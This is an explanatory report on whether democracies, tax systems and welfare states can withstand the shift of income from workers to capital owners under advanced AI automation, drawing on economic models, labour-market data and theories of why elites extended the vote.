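# Can political institutions cope with the distributional shocks of advanced automation?

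## The question and where it stands in late 2026

Advanced automation is the use of machines, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots, for work that until recently only people could do. Most working-age households live on wages, and most governments of rich countries rely heavily on taxing them. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment brought in just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the United Kingdom. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do nearly any task a person can.) If machines took over much of the work, income would shift from workers to the owners of the machines, and political power might shift with it. The question is whether parliaments, courts, parties and welfare systems could cope with these changes.

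A distributional shock is a fast, large change in who receives a society's income, whether or not total income grows. Economists track these shocks with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital (machines, buildings, land and company shares).

A distributional shock changes how income is divided, which a recession need not do. Suppose an economy's total income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, so the labour share is 60%. A recession might cut the total to 95, with 57 for workers and 38 for owners. Both groups are 5% poorer, but their shares have not changed. Now suppose instead that automation raises the total to 150 while wages fall to 45. The labour share drops to 30%, workers are a quarter poorer, and owners' income rises from 40 to 105.

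A falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. If total income rose from 100 to 150 and wages rose from 60 to 75, labour's share would fall from 60% to 50%, yet workers would be a quarter better off. They would, however, have a smaller share of the money available to buy newspapers, hire lobbyists and fund campaigns.

In the bad version of the example, owners could give workers 15 to restore what they had lost and still keep 90, more than twice what the owners started with. Society could therefore compensate everyone, which it often can't do in a slump, so poverty becomes much more of a political choice. But political support for compensation may be harder to win. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay of May 2026, argues that the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of public works and social insurance in the 1930s, was possible partly because the Depression had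 hurt financiers as well as farmers and the unemployed. In a boom without jobs, the people at the top have no such losses to give them a reason to support reform.

The answer also depends on whether automation is partial or full. Under partial automation, machines replace many workers but employers still need some, while under full automation machines can do all essential work. Economists' models give very different wages for the two cases. The politics differ too, because workers can win concessions by striking only while employers still need them. Dorrell's examples are Hollywood screenwriters, who won limits on AI in scriptwriting in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months, and US dockworkers, who failed to get a total ban on automation but won protections against fully automated equipment.

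### Liberty, democracy and state capacity

People who worry about this shock often want to protect "democratic institutions", a phrase that combines liberty, democracy and state capacity. Liberty here means civil rights, the rule of law and limits on the power of any one person or body. Democracy means rule by leaders chosen in fair elections in which nearly all adults may vote. State capacity is a state's ability to tax, keep order and carry out its decisions.

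A country can have liberty, democracy or an effective state without the others. In the last decades of British rule, Hong Kong had independent courts and a free press but very little democracy, and London appointed its governor. Liberia held a fair presidential election in 2005, but after years of civil war the state relied on some 15,000 United Nations troops to do much of the work of keeping order. The Soviet Union taxed, conscripted and policed more than 200 million people without allowing them free elections or free speech.

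The distinction matters in practice because a reform can strengthen one of these and damage another. For example, a tax office with the power to trace all machine income can also track the money that reaches an opposition party.

### What coping would mean

In this report, a society copes with the shock if its people keep a decent income, they can still remove their rulers, and the change happens without large-scale violence.

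The income can be a wage, a public payment or a dividend, provided people can live on it by the ordinary standards of their country. Removing rulers requires both holding a vote and the losers leaving office. Violence includes what governments do to their own people, so a regime that prevents revolt by mass imprisonment and killing does not pass the test.

Passing one test does not guarantee passing the others. A government that owned the machines, paid everyone generously and never held another election would do well on income, perhaps well on peace, and fail completely on removal. Germany in the 1930s is the standard example of failure after an economic collapse. Dorrell puts unemployment there at just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Because this happened in a depression, it is evidence about mass joblessness but only indirectly about joblessness in a boom.

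*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* treats the Industrial Revolution as the closest historical match and describes a political adjustment that took most of a century and passed through revolutions and near-revolutions. Institutions coped in the end, but most people who lived through the first decades would not have said so. The tests therefore apply to the transition as well as the outcome, and a good settlement two generations later does not make up for failing them in the meantime.

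### How much work machines can do

Most AI benchmarks are a poor guide to paid work because they consist of short tasks that are easy to grade. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide, built from 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken more than 100 hours.

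An AI agent (a model that can operate a computer by itself over many steps) receives the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the job they ordered. The agent's automation rate is the percentage of projects on which it succeeds.

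In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 it was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best rate rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, and about half of the increase came from the newest model, since the next best entries in the same table are around 21%.

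Some of the rise comes from a better setup around the models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. This makes it harder to measure the models alone, but that hardly matters here, since an employer would buy the whole setup. Cost may matter more. The spending cap for Fable 5 was $150 a project, not far below the median human price, so an employer could save little on a small job.

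One finding from July is that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours. Skilled workers are therefore not protected from automation just because their projects are long or demanding.

The 41.3% figure still doesn't measure the share of jobs, or even of office jobs, that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to show. Every project also came with a complete brief, whereas employees spend much of their day finding out what needs to be done.

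Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tried to capture more of this by testing models on their own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models earned about 65% of the available marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two strongest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that does much of a job well is useful to an employer, but a person still has to do the rest, so the job is only partly automated.

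### What has happened to jobs

The employment figures show no jump comparable to the one in the index. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and new claims for unemployment benefit had just fallen to their lowest level in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026).

The low unemployment rate makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and the rate fell because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people. There was no sign of a wave of discouraged workers, who aren't counted as unemployed once they stop looking for work. The number of people who wanted work but weren't counted in the labour force fell by 547,000 to about 5.5 million, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026).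 Economists mostly attribute the smaller labour force to retirements and tighter immigration.

The most quoted count of AI layoffs, from the bank Goldman Sachs, is 208,000 in the United States between May 2023 and October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) explains that the count covers cuts that companies announced and themselves attributed to AI. It could be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or too low, because it omits posts that employers quietly left unfilled.

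Even a large error in the count would matter little. It comes to about 5,000 layoffs a month, while US layoffs of all kinds totalled 1.6 million in October 2026, according to official figures in Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026). Goldman Sachs's estimate of the net effect on hiring does not rely on company announcements. Its economists estimate that AI eliminates roughly 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers and adds about 9,000 by making workers more productive, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month is noticeable but small in a labour force of 170 million.

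Evidence from other rich countries is similar. In 2026 the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers across 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of firms that use AI had cut staff in the past year, while 39% had added staff. Among firms that do not use AI, 12% had cut staff. Only 9% of the AI-using firms that cut staff said AI played a major role.

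Where AI played some part, 47% of the employers concerned said inexperienced staff had suffered more, and 9% said the opposite. This is the most suggestive sign of trouble in the data, though those employers make up less than 2% of AI-using firms. The OECD also notes that young people's difficulty in finding work began before generative AI spread, according to Journal du Net's *L'OCDE affirme que l'IA ne provoque pas de "baisse généralisée" de l'emploi* (2026).

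AI capabilities are growing fast, but the large employment shock has not arrived. Slow adoption explains at least part of the gap. In most of the OECD and G20 countries, 60–75% of adults occasionally use generative AI, but fewer than 10% use it daily for work, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). Firms have to reorganise before they can replace workers, and most have not reorganised.

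The calm figures are consistent with very different futures. AI may go on changing more jobs than it removes, as earlier technologies mostly did. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects net job losses below 2–4% over five years. Or the shock may come late and fast, once firms catch up with what the models can already do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. In today's US labour force that would be 17 to 34 million people, compared with 6.9 million now. We cannot tell from present data which of them is closer to right, and if Amodei is, institutions may get little warning from the statistics.

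### The claims to test

The argument that democracy would fail to cope does not depend on a date. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, set out its core as a loop. Displaced workers mean greater inequality, which corrodes democracy through elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent. A weaker democracy is then less able to reduce inequality, and the loop starts again. Spelled out with the steps that other writers add, the case rests on four claims:

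1. Income moves to owners. This could fail if wages hold up, or if most people come to own a share of the machines.
2. Ordinary people lose bargaining power, meaning what a group can withhold or threaten (work, taxes, military service, revolt) to win concessions. This is a claim about what the many lose, and it could hold even if every one of them received a comfortable allowance.
3. Wealth buys influence. Owners would have to turn money into control over laws, public bodies or information, and do it faster than rules on campaign finance, lobbying and monopoly can stop them.
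4. Elections respond too slowly or badly. Voters would still outnumber owners by a wide margin, so the pessimist has to explain why they would not simply vote for redistribution, or why they would vote for somebody who makes things worse.

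## How automation moves income from workers to owners

US workers receive a little over half of the country's income because firms could produce very little without them. The pessimist's first claim is that AI removes firms' need for workers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) makes this case with a model of a few equations. It defines transformative AI as software that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, which amounts to full automation.

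### From tool to substitute

In the model, output (Y) needs two things. One is physical capital (K), which covers machines and buildings but also computer chips and robots. The other is cognitive work (S), the thinking that tells the machines what to do. It can come from people (H) or from AI software (AI). In symbols:

Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

Capital and cognitive work are complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other. A warehouse full of robots produces nothing without instructions, and instructions alone move no boxes. Growiec and colleagues illustrate this with a formula that economists often use for such inputs:

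Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ), with θ below 0

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

Here α and β are weights between 0 and 1. Because θ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and an input's share of income grows as it becomes scarcer relative to the other. The most important parameter, ω, describes how easily people and AI can substitute for each other. If ω is negative, they are also complements. If ω is between 0 and 1, AI can do all the thinking without people.

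While AI is only a tool, ω is negative. The supply of AI grows much faster than that of human thinking, so human thinking becomes the scarce input. AI's share of income rises at first and then shrinks towards zero, and workers end up with all the income that does not go to capital.

Then AI can do some essential tasks alone, while others still need a person. Workers move into the remaining tasks, which become the bottleneck, and the price of those tasks rises. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is why haircuts have become more expensive relative to televisions. Inequality may stay high for longer than when AI was only a tool, but the long-run shares of income are the same. In this model, workers lose ground only temporarily, as long as some essential work still needs them.

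Full automation changes the outcome because ω becomes positive. AI does nearly all the cognitive work, and firms can copy the AI onto any chips they have. Cognitive work is then plentiful and hardware is scarce, so the share of income going to capital, especially compute and robots, rises towards 100%. The shares going to human work and AI software fall towards zero.

For example, suppose α is 0.5 and θ is −1, and an economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 units of cognitive work, all done by humans. Output is 100, and workers and owners get 50 each. If 800 units of AI that can replace human work one for one are then added, output rises only to 180, because there is too little capital to match the added cognitive work. Capital earns 162, AI software earns 16, and workers get 2.

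Suppose the owners then build more machines, until there are 900 units of capital as well. Output reaches 900, nine times its original level, and wages return to their starting level of 50. In this example, investment can restore wages but not the workers' share of output, which has dropped from 50% to under 6%.

Growiec and colleagues deliberately assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, say little about monopoly, and give no dates or magnitudes. They model where income would go if full automation arrived, but don't predict whether it will.

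### One brain each

A shift from wages to capital income raises inequality because ownership of capital can be much more concentrated than the ability to work. As Growiec and colleagues put it, everyone has exactly one brain. Talent and schooling vary, but nobody can acquire more brains or leave them to their children, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. They expect AI ownership to be more concentrated than capital in general, because few companies can afford to train the best models, and a company with a leading model can serve more customers just by adding chips.

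As capital's share of income approaches 100%, income inequality approaches the inequality of capital ownership. Income inequality may temporarily exceed ownership inequality, since the owners of AI software could earn a great deal before hardware becomes the bottleneck.

In a hypothetical society, 100 people share an income of 100. Wages make up 60 of this and are spread evenly, while ten people own 80% of the capital. The other ninety earn 54 in wages and 8 from capital, a total of 62, or 62% of all income. If output doubles to 200 while the labour share falls to 20%, wages fall to 40 and capital income rises to 160. The ninety then get 36 in wages and 32 from capital, or 68 in total. They are about 10% richer than before, but their share of all income has fallen from 62% to 34%.

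Each of the ten used to receive about five and a half times as much as each of the ninety, and now receives more than seventeen times as much. Some of the ninety also lose income, which the group's average does not show. The income of a worker among them who owns no capital falls by a third, from 0.6 to 0.4, even though the society's income has doubled.

If the labour share fell to zero, the ninety would have only their 20% of capital income. Output would have to reach 310, more than three times its starting level, for them to get their original 62 back.

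AI may affect different workers than earlier automation did. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) uses British household data to show that about 60% of workers around the 90th percentile of income are in occupations where AI can perform a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. In the paper's simulation, AI therefore lowers the Gini coefficient for wages by 1.73 points (on a scale of 0 to 100), whereas earlier automation of routine work raised it by 2.05.

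The Gini coefficient for wealth, however, rises by 7.18 points. High earners lose some wages, but they own most of the shares, and returns on shares rise. If AI also makes well-paid workers more productive, which Rockall and colleagues think plausible, the wage gap narrows less or not at all. A government that tracked only the gap between high and low wages could miss most of the change in inequality.

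### Do wages have to fall?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) give a careful account of when wages would not collapse under automation. They break all work into very small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As technology advances, machines can do every task up to a higher point in the ranking.

Wages then depend largely on whether the ranking of tasks by difficulty has an end. They may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that machines can't yet do. If there is a hardest human task, machines will eventually be able to do it and wages will collapse, however much people save. The main argument for an end is that the human brain has finite computing capacity, and the main counterargument is that societies may refuse to automate certain work, even if machines can do it.

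Wages can also collapse well before machines can do every task. At first, the tasks that only people can do are numerous enough to employ everyone, so labour is scarce and well paid. Once too few of these tasks remain, some workers have to do tasks that machines can also do. Nobody will pay them more than the machine costs, and competition lowers everyone's wage to that level. Building more machines helps, because it makes the remaining human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

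*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises simulations of four automation scenarios. In the first, automation continues at its past pace, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising. In two others, full automation arrives after 20 years or after 5. Output grows far faster in both, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the 20-year scenario wages rise before they collapse, so workers might feel reassured for years.

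The fourth version matters most for institutions. AI rapidly automates a large block of work, perhaps most office jobs, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse, investment slowly catches up, and wages then recover and grow with output. The long-run outcome is good, but a government would first have to get through years when wages are far down while output grows, and voters are unlikely to wait patiently for capital to accumulate.

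Korinek and Suh also examine what they call nostalgic jobs, such as those of priests and judges, which are kept for humans even though machines could do them. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after full automation became technically possible. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would lose an ever larger part of its potential output. Both remedies are political choices, and workers might no longer have the political power to get them.

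Autor and Kausik (2026) challenge the pessimists more directly, arguing in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a lower labour share usually raises wages. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour, and automation lowers the labour share but raises output per hour. For any given amount of capital per worker, some labour share maximises the average wage. When the labour share is above that level, further automation benefits the average worker.

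Autor and Kausik estimate that in the United States and eleven other rich countries, the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (about half a percentage point) goes with average wages 2.4% higher. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the other countries, the labour share rose slightly after 1995, and they estimate that this held wages back.

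This is good evidence that a fall in the labour share need not be a disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about very large falls, because the estimates come from decades in which the US labour share declined by about 0.1% a year. Wages must reach zero if the share does. In the invented society above, the share fell by two-thirds, so output had to triple to keep wages level, but it only doubled.

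The result also requires competitive markets. If the labour share falls because a few firms have gained the power to overcharge, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. They warn that wages could drop in some sectors while the average rises, and that concentrated ownership could endanger democracy even if pay rises.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast how the US economy would look in 2030 and 2050. They also said what they would expect if AI progress were rapid, with systems that surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave that scenario a 14%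 chance on average.

The median forecasts for 2050 were as follows.

| US measure | Recent level | Economists, overall view | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
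| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |

Every group expects income and wealth to shift towards owners. Economists expect a larger shift if AI is better, but they do not expect most people to become poorer. If AI progresses rapidly, their growth forecasts imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast, while the median household's income would be only about 7% higher, with owners receiving much of the difference.

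The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, shows that the economists were far from certain. Under rapid progress, their 80% range is 1% to 7% a year for growth and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force. A share of 45.5% would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

The survey's sample and timing are reasons to discount it somewhat. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 121, and only two of the economists came from their group of especially well-known economists. The survey also closed before most of the past year's jump in the share of freelance projects that AI agents can complete.

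Still, faster AI progress would not by itself overturn the forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Many economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. On this view, even a machine that can do most jobs would spread slowly, and people would stay employed doing the tasks it can't do.

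These forecasts may differ from the wage collapse in the models because the survey's scenario automates most tasks, but not all. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, capital's share of income reaches 100% only when no essential task needs a person. An economist could fully accept that model and still forecast a labour share of 45%.

So far, the national figures support the less alarmed economists. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, found no decline in labour's share of US income more than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. His finding depends on a correction that has mattered more since customs duties surged. Neither this finding nor the steady employment figures rule out a later shock.

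### The hole in public revenue

Governments could in principle tax the owners and pay everyone else. But they now raise much of their money from work, about two-thirds in the United States and nearly half in Britain on Dorrell's figures. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a fall in wages would therefore cut revenue. This would happen when far more people needed help.

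Capital income would be growing at the same time, but governments tax it lightly. Dorrell quotes an estimate by Acemoglu that US taxes add about 25% to the cost of labour and only about 5% to the cost of equipment and software. This gap also gives firms a reason to automate even where machines are no better than people. The International Monetary Fund (2024) reports that since the 1980s the tax burden on capital income has fallen steadily in advanced economies while the burden on labour income has risen.

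Suppose the invented society taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 5%, which is a crude use of Acemoglu's numbers. At the start the government collects 15 from wages and 2 from capital, or 17% of all income. After automation it collects 10 from wages and 8 from capital. The total of 18 is slightly more than before but only 9% of all income, and many more people may need the government's support.

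Growth can thus hide the damage, which is why some analysts think the worry is overblown. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes taxes on the use of AI, modelled how fast the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped. It found in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) that the share would have to go from 57% to 52% in a single year. The economists in the survey expect a fall of about that size to take until 2050. ITIF is probably right that revenue is unlikely to collapse soon, but a government with millions of displaced workers to support needs revenue to grow.

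Taxing capital more is the obvious response, and the main obstacle is that capital can leave. Unlike a nurse's job in Ohio, a software company's profits can move to a tax haven, at least on paper. To limit this, over 140 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for multinational companies, an agreement the IMF called a step in the right direction.

Higher capital taxes may also reduce total income. Rockall and colleagues simulated a 15% tax on capital in the United Kingdom, using a version of their model in which firms decide how much AI to adopt. The tax lowered the Gini coefficient by 3.4 points for wages and 3.7 points for wealth. It also cut output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%, partly because firms adopted less AI. The loss was nearly twice what the same tax would have caused during earlier automation, because AI can replace highly paid workers, so firms give up larger savings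 when they adopt less of it.

The policy gives up a great deal of income for a moderate gain in equality. Dorrell quotes the paper's conclusion that households lose more than twice as much income as the government collects, although many end up better off once it pays the money out. A majority might therefore vote for a policy that makes the country as a whole much poorer.

The size of the loss depends on how strongly firms and savers react, and other models would give different numbers. Rockall and colleagues also assumed a wave of AI about as large as past automation, with most people still working. Their estimate is a serious reason to avoid heavy capital taxes in the next few years, but it is much less relevant to an economy in which wages have nearly vanished and there is little besides capital to tax.

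### Which taxes and transfers would still work

Growiec and colleagues use their model to test which of the main proposals would reduce inequality in the long run. They find that universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, does little by itself, and that its effect depends on who pays for it. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in productive assets and the income from them. The other policies they compare are different ways to fund a basic income.

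| Policy | Long-run inequality of income | Inequality of capital ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Lower | Unchanged |
| Permits to build chips and robots, which the state sells | Lower | Unchanged |
| Tax on land or energy | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain | Unchanged |
| Tax on consumption | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain | Unchanged |
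| Tax on the use of AI software | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The ranking is the same under partial and full automation, and it follows from where the income goes. If nearly all of it goes to the owners of chips and robots, a policy has to reach those owners to do much good. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies bill for, might work even better than a capital tax at first, because so few people own the AI companies. But in the model, software eventually becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, so a token tax would then raise almost nothing.

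That conclusion about token taxes is less certain than the rest. It assumes that the income from software shrinks as software becomes abundant, but the few companies with the best models might be able to keep their prices high. Growiec and colleagues describe AI as an industry prone to natural monopoly, but their model doesn't determine how much monopoly profit would survive. If a lot did, a tax on AI use would keep raising money.

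Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption while AI is displacing workers, because people spend money whether it comes from wages or dividends, and a steady consumption tax does not discourage investment. But poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax falls hardest on them unless the government returns the money.

Korinek and Lockwood do not expect consumption taxes to be enough forever. They describe a second stage in which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of what the economy produces, for instance to build more of themselves. Human consumption would then be a small part of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare choosing the tax rate to harvesting, where taking more today leaves less to grow for tomorrow. The right rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future.

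Nobody can move land abroad to avoid a tax, and governments can measure energy use with existing meters. But land and other natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, so a tax on them could not replace the revenue from taxes on wages for a long time. Permits for chips and robots are harder to dodge than a tax on profits because a company has to buy them before it builds anything.

In the invented society, the government could bring the ninety back to 62% of income by taxing capital income at 50% and sharing the proceeds equally among all 100 people. The tax would raise 80, and the ninety would end up with 124 of the total income of 200. The government could instead divide half of all capital into equal stakes, one owned by each person, and the ninety would also receive 124.

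Either way the amounts are very large. The tax rate is more than three times the one that Rockall and colleagues found costly, and the example leaves out such costs. The model of Growiec and colleagues largely leaves them out too, since it ranks policies by their effect on inequality and doesn't calculate how much each would reduce output. Growiec and colleagues suggest that universal basic capital might avoid some of the harm, because it could reduce the need for high taxes on capital. That would depend on how the state acquired the assets.

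With the tax, the ten still own 80% of the capital, and the ninety depend on a payment that parliament has to keep renewing. With equal stakes, the ten own 45% and the ninety own 55%. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or ownership would soon concentrate again. They also suspect that owners who kept their capital but lost half the income from it would hide profits, move assets abroad and lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than the economy.

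## Why elites accepted democracy, and whether they still would

A parliament can tax the owners of machines only as long as those owners tolerate parliaments, and for most of history rich minorities did not. A common explanation for why they gave way in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries is that they needed ordinary people's work and feared their anger. The pessimist's claim that automation will destroy ordinary people's bargaining power relies heavily on this explanation. If elites accepted democracy for other reasons, losing that power may matter less.

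Peaceful extensions of the vote are puzzling because they dilute the power of existing voters. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, note that these extensions are hard to explain with standard economic models of politics. The old voters were mostly rich and the new ones mostly poor, so everybody could see that the new voters would end up taxing the old ones.

### A promise nobody would believe

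The best-known answer comes from *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), which models a society where a rich elite holds all political power and a poor majority can sometimes overthrow it. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it will give up a lot to avoid one. It can give the poor either money or the franchise, which is the right to vote.

The elite might prefer to offer the poor money rather than democracy, but the poor would expect the payments to stop once the protests ended. The threat of revolution is usually temporary, since it tends to follow a lost war or an economic slump. Once it has passed, the elite still sets the taxes and no longer has a reason to keep its word. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise isn't credible because the person making it will later be free to break it.

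Extending the vote solves the problem by changing who sets the taxes. In a democracy the deciding voter is poor, so the transfers continue after the crowds have gone. The elite in the model is no more generous than before, but it has given up the power to end the transfers.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose democracy would transfer 15 a year from the elite to the poor, and people value next year's money at 95% of this year's. Democracy is then worth 300 to the poor in today's terms. Now suppose the elite keeps power and pays 15 only when revolution threatens, which happens this year and in an average of one year in ten after that. Those payments are worth 15 now plus 28.5 for all later years, or 43.5. If the poor think a revolution would be worth 200 to them, they will revolt unless the elite gives them the vote.

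A better-organised majority might get less democracy. If the poor could threaten revolution in eight years out of ten, the same promise would be worth 243, because the elite would have to keep paying. The poor would then accept the money and leave the elite in power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain imperial Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe. Bismarck's government introduced social insurance, while landowners and industrialists kept control of a state whose parliament could not appoint ministers.

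By the same logic, if owners paid a basic income out of fear, they would stop once they were no longer afraid. A movement would do better to keep its influence over who governs than to trade it for generous payments.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to the original paper, but *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Robinson and Acemoglu, 2005) also uses the commitment problem to explain why elites create democracies when repression is costly.

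### The British Reform Acts

Britain is the theory's main historical case. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first Reform Act, told parliament in 1831 that he was firmly against universal suffrage and wanted to remove the need for a revolution. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," he said. The bill followed twenty years of unrest, from the Luddite riots to the Swing Riots of 1830.

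The Act of 1832 raised the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. The Chartists, a mass movement for wider voting rights, campaigned through the 1830s and 1840s but won no extension of the vote at the time, which is a problem for a theory that elites extend the vote in response to threats. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to the upper part of the working class, but by then there was less unrest, and the House of Commons saw no need for it.

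After a sharp economic downturn, rioters fought in Hyde Park in July 1866. Britain's Reform Act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made workers the majority in every urban constituency. The Act of 1884 then doubled the electorate.

Redistribution followed slowly. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Health insurance, unemployment insurance and state pensions came between 1906 and 1914, some forty years after the second Act. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, although the First World War surely accounts for part of that. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite estimates that the Gini coefficient for income fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901, but warn that the data are not very reliable.

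Grey's speech is the best quotation for the theory, but his Act fits the model badly because it gave the vote mainly to the middle class. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor outnumbered at the polls is useless as a commitment, because the people who might revolt still don't set the taxes. The Acts of 1867 and 1884 fit the model much better.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider whether party rivalry could explain the reforms. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped defeat a mild Liberal bill in 1866, then passed a more radical one a year later, perhaps hoping the new voters would reward them. But the Act enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong. They lost the 1868 election. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was unavoidable and competed to shape it.

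They reject changing values as the main cause because of the timing. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet elites in Sweden and Germany resisted for decades longer than those in Britain and France. However, they attribute women's suffrage mostly to changed attitudes, since votes for women did little to move money from rich to poor.

The timing is good evidence that values aren't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that they played no part, since a crowd that demands the vote rather than bread already has ideas about who should govern.

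### When repression is cheaper

Elites' third option is to fight. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) presents a model in which the elite can hire an army that completely removes the threat of revolution. The elite does this whenever the army costs less than the taxes the elite would pay in a democracy.

In a hypothetical example, an elite has an income of 60. Before automation, democracy would cost it 15 in taxes and repression would cost it 25. After automation, far more people live on public payments, so voters demand 40 in taxes. Repression now costs only 5, because machines do much of the surveillance and fighting.

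| The elite's choice | It keeps, before automation | It keeps, after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept democracy | 45 | 20 |
| Repress | 35 | 55 |
| Face a revolution | 0 | 0 |

The elite concedes democracy before automation but chooses repression afterwards. Either change in costs would have been enough by itself. If voters asked for 40, the elite would choose repression even at its old cost of 25. If repression cost only 5, the elite would choose it even if democracy still cost only 15. Limiting inequality therefore does not protect a society from repression once repression has become very cheap.

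In this version of the model, democracy emerges at intermediate levels of inequality. In a fairly equal society, the poor have little to gain from a revolution, and modest transfers are enough to prevent one. In a very unequal society, the elite has so much to lose that it pays soldiers to repress the poor, as Acemoglu and Robinson think elites did in El Salvador in 1932 and Indonesia in 1965. Nineteenth-century Britain was unequal enough for unrest but apparently not for permanent military rule. Automation could push a society out of this middle range.

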